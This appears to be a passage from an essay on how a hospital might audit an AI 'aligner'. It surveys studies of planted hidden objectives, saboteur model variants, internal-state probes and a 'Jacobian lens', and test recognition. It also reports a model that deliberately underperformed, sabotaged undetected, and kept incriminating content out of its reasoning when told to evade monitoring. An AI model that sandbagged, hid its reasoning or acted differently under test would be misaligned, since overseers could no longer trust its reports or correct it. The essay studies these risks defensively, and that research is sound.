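Coherence can be measured without outside ground truth because it is only how well an aligner's choices agree with one another, so coherent choices may not reflect what the aligner itself believes. An aligner that always picked what its reviewers would pick would look coherent if the reviewers' choices were coherent, even if it would choose differently without them. The choices in these tests are also answers to questions, and they may not match what the system does with real patients.

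Choices are more useful for catching a false self-description. Yamin and colleagues found that, in medical decisions, a model's stated trade-offs can be a poor guide to its choices. If the aligner says that patients' peace of mind matters more than speed but keeps choosing the faster option, the hospital has learned that the aligner's account of its values is wrong. The hospital still has to find out whether patients would prefer the stated values or those that guide the aligner's choices.

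### Audits with a planted answer

Researchers can measure how well auditors find hidden aims by planting one in a model. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) uses King Lear to introduce the problem of hidden aims. Lear divided his kingdom according to how much his daughters said they loved him. They knew he was testing them, and two told him what he wanted to hear.

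Anthropic's researchers built a model with much the same fault. They taught it about errors in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. It also began doing other things it believed reward models favour, including some that training had never rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Because the researchers had planted the objective, they could check the teams' answers more reliably than is usually possible. With only four teams, though, the result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 25%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released a similar model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so that others can test their own methods.

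Treutlein and colleagues tested the audit Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They made five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of them saboteurs. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations and summarised them. A researcher who does this job in real audits then had two hours to classify the models, and got all five right.

The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged the damning conversations when it judged them one by one, but they no longer stood out when it combined thousands of results, many of which contained some erratic behaviour. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the worst scores. The researcher therefore helped mainly by reading individual cases that an AI had already flagged, and a hospital could do the same at little expense.

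The saboteurs were easier targets than the model that concealed its aim in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Nobody had trained them to hide, and some sabotaged work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to notice. But the two harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the comparison harder. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded alone if those two models had behaved as well as the released ones.

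An auditor looking for sabotage or flattery could miss an aligner's mistaken belief about patients. An aligner that sincerely believes in being frank with them has no hidden aim, so even its cruelest message might not look suspicious. To learn whether audits catch such beliefs, the developer could train a copy of the aligner to believe, for instance, that older patients don't want to make their own decisions, and then see whether auditors who haven't been told about the belief can find it.

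### Reading the system's internal state

Auditors can also look at the numbers a model computes internally. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* describes an experiment by Mallen and others (2023), who trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. They then read the models' internal activity with simple detectors called probes. In the middle layers, the probes often found knowledge that didn't depend on what the model went on to say. The researchers knew the right answers because they had planted the errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also cites work by Burns and others (2022), who found, without using labelled answers, internal patterns that track truth.

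A probe trained on human labels has the same problem as the reporter, because it may detect what a person would believe instead of what the system has inferred. The "Bob" experiment is only a weak test of this, since the errors were quirks of the model rather than mistakes people make. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under overseers of varying quality and then asking it to behave as if an ideal one were watching. Nobody can supply the ideal overseer's labels, so the model still has to extrapolate from the labels of weaker overseers.

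The test models may also have been too easy. Finke (2026) argues in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that earlier ones fall short in several respects. He trained models that look for security flaws in code but withhold what they find when they think the overseer doesn't already know it. His strongest model is still good at finding flaws, and it resists attempts to extract what it found substantially better than earlier test models do. Methods that worked on the earlier models therefore need testing again.

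A newer method doesn't depend on labelled answers at all. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Anthropic researchers look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does. A language model processes text in layers and picks its next word from the last one. The researchers measured how a small change at an earlier layer affects the last layer, now and later in the text, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Apart from some rescaling, their "Jacobian lens" is:

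word scores = W × J × h

Here h is the activity at the earlier layer, J is the table of average effects, and W is the table that turns the model's last layer into a score for each word. The top-scoring words are the ones the activity would tend to make the model say.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers also tried it on two models with planted misbehaviour. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to score well with biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. Because the misbehaviour was planted, the researchers could check the lens's output against it. But two models are too few to establish a success rate, and an auditor who didn't already know about the misbehaviour might infer less from the same words. Hugging Face's *J-Space*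 reproduces a small example on an open model, which shows that outsiders can use the tool.

The lens shows only single words or parts of words, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It might show "honest" and "prognosis" while the aligner drafts a message, but not the belief that patients want their full prognosis right away. Much of what a model does also happens outside the part the lens can read. When Anthropic prevented Claude from using that part, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex reasoning. A habit of frankness might therefore shape what the aligner writes without appearing in the lens's readings.

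In one experiment from the same paper, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the lens. When the researchers removed those concepts from the model's internal activity, most of the improvement disappeared, so in this case the words reflected something that affected behaviour. The experiment also shows that training a model on how to answer questions can change the internal signs an auditor looks for, so a developer should keep some questions and readings out of training.

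### Recognised tests and incomplete reasoning

The results of all these methods are harder to interpret if a system behaves differently when it recognises a test. The lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while a model was being evaluated, and suppressing those concepts could reveal hidden malicious tendencies. A model may therefore do well partly because it noticed it was being tested.

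Newer models often recognise when they are being tested. According to the news site Forkast, the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company's own measure of whether a model is thinking about how it will be graded covers only what the model writes in its reasoning, so it would miss a model that did so without writing it down. In an update six days after release, OpenAI added that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

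Written reasoning exposed the saboteur that refused the false order, but developers can't rely on written reasoning to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

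These findings come mostly from tests that instructed the model to hide, so they show what it can do rather than what it usually does. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, OpenAI's checks flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. Forkast also reports that monitors that look only at actions work better on Astra than on Sol. For the hospital, then, reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence about what the aligner believes. The training examples the aligner writes are better evidence of what it will teach the assistant.

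### What a person's answer adds

Suppose that the hospital's reviewers think nearly all patients want their survival odds at once, when in fact three in ten don't. If the hospital had good internal evidence, which current tools can't yet provide for a belief like this, it could combine it with patients' answers:

| The aligner's fault | What it tells reviewers | Internal evidence | Patients' answers | What would help |
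|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is sincerely mistaken | Nearly all want the odds | Fits what it says | Contradict it | More evidence from patients |
| It repeats what reviewers believe | Nearly all want the odds | Conflicts with what it says | Contradict it | Training that rewards accuracy over approval |
| It knows and reports the truth but acts otherwise | Three in ten don't | Fits what it says | Agree with it | Checking the examples it writes |

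In the first two rows, patients' answers reveal that the aligner's report is wrong, and internal evidence shows whether the aligner believes what it reports. The difference matters because the aligner in the second row already knows what patients want, so giving it more survey data would not change its reports as long as training rewarded it for agreeing with the reviewers. Internal evidence alone would not reveal the first aligner's error, because that aligner honestly reports its false belief.

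Some invented numbers show how much the combination could add. Suppose the aligner is as likely to be honest as to be repeating what reviewers believe. On ordinary questions both kinds of aligner answer correctly 95% of the time, so a correct answer leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The hospital then asks a question that reviewers usually get wrong and patients have already answered. An honest aligner gets it right 80% of the time and the other kind 20%, so a correct answer makes the odds of honesty 4 to 1. An internal check that stays quiet for 90% of honest aligners and 40% of the others adds a factor of 2.25:

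4 × 2.25 = 9 to 1, or a 90% chance that the aligner is honest

This assumes that the two checks fail independently. An aligner that recognised both as tests could pass both, and the true odds would then be much lower.

Human queries are therefore most valuable when the person answering knows something the reviewers don't. The patient knows whether she was alone, and a month later she knows whether she is glad she read the message. The two reporters barely differ on questions about her own present wishes, because a system that accurately predicts her sincere answer has also learned most of what the hospital wanted to know. They can still differ on questions about consequences whenever she could be wrong, such as whether the message changed her decision to stop treatment. Internal evidence is most useful for those questions, because nobody's answer can settle them.

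The hospital should record internal readings with each of the aligner's predictions before patients answer. If the readings repeatedly flagged errors that patients later confirmed, the hospital would have some reason to rely on them in similar cases that no patient has judged. Readings that had only matched the reviewers' opinions would provide no such reason, since a human simulator would produce the same record.
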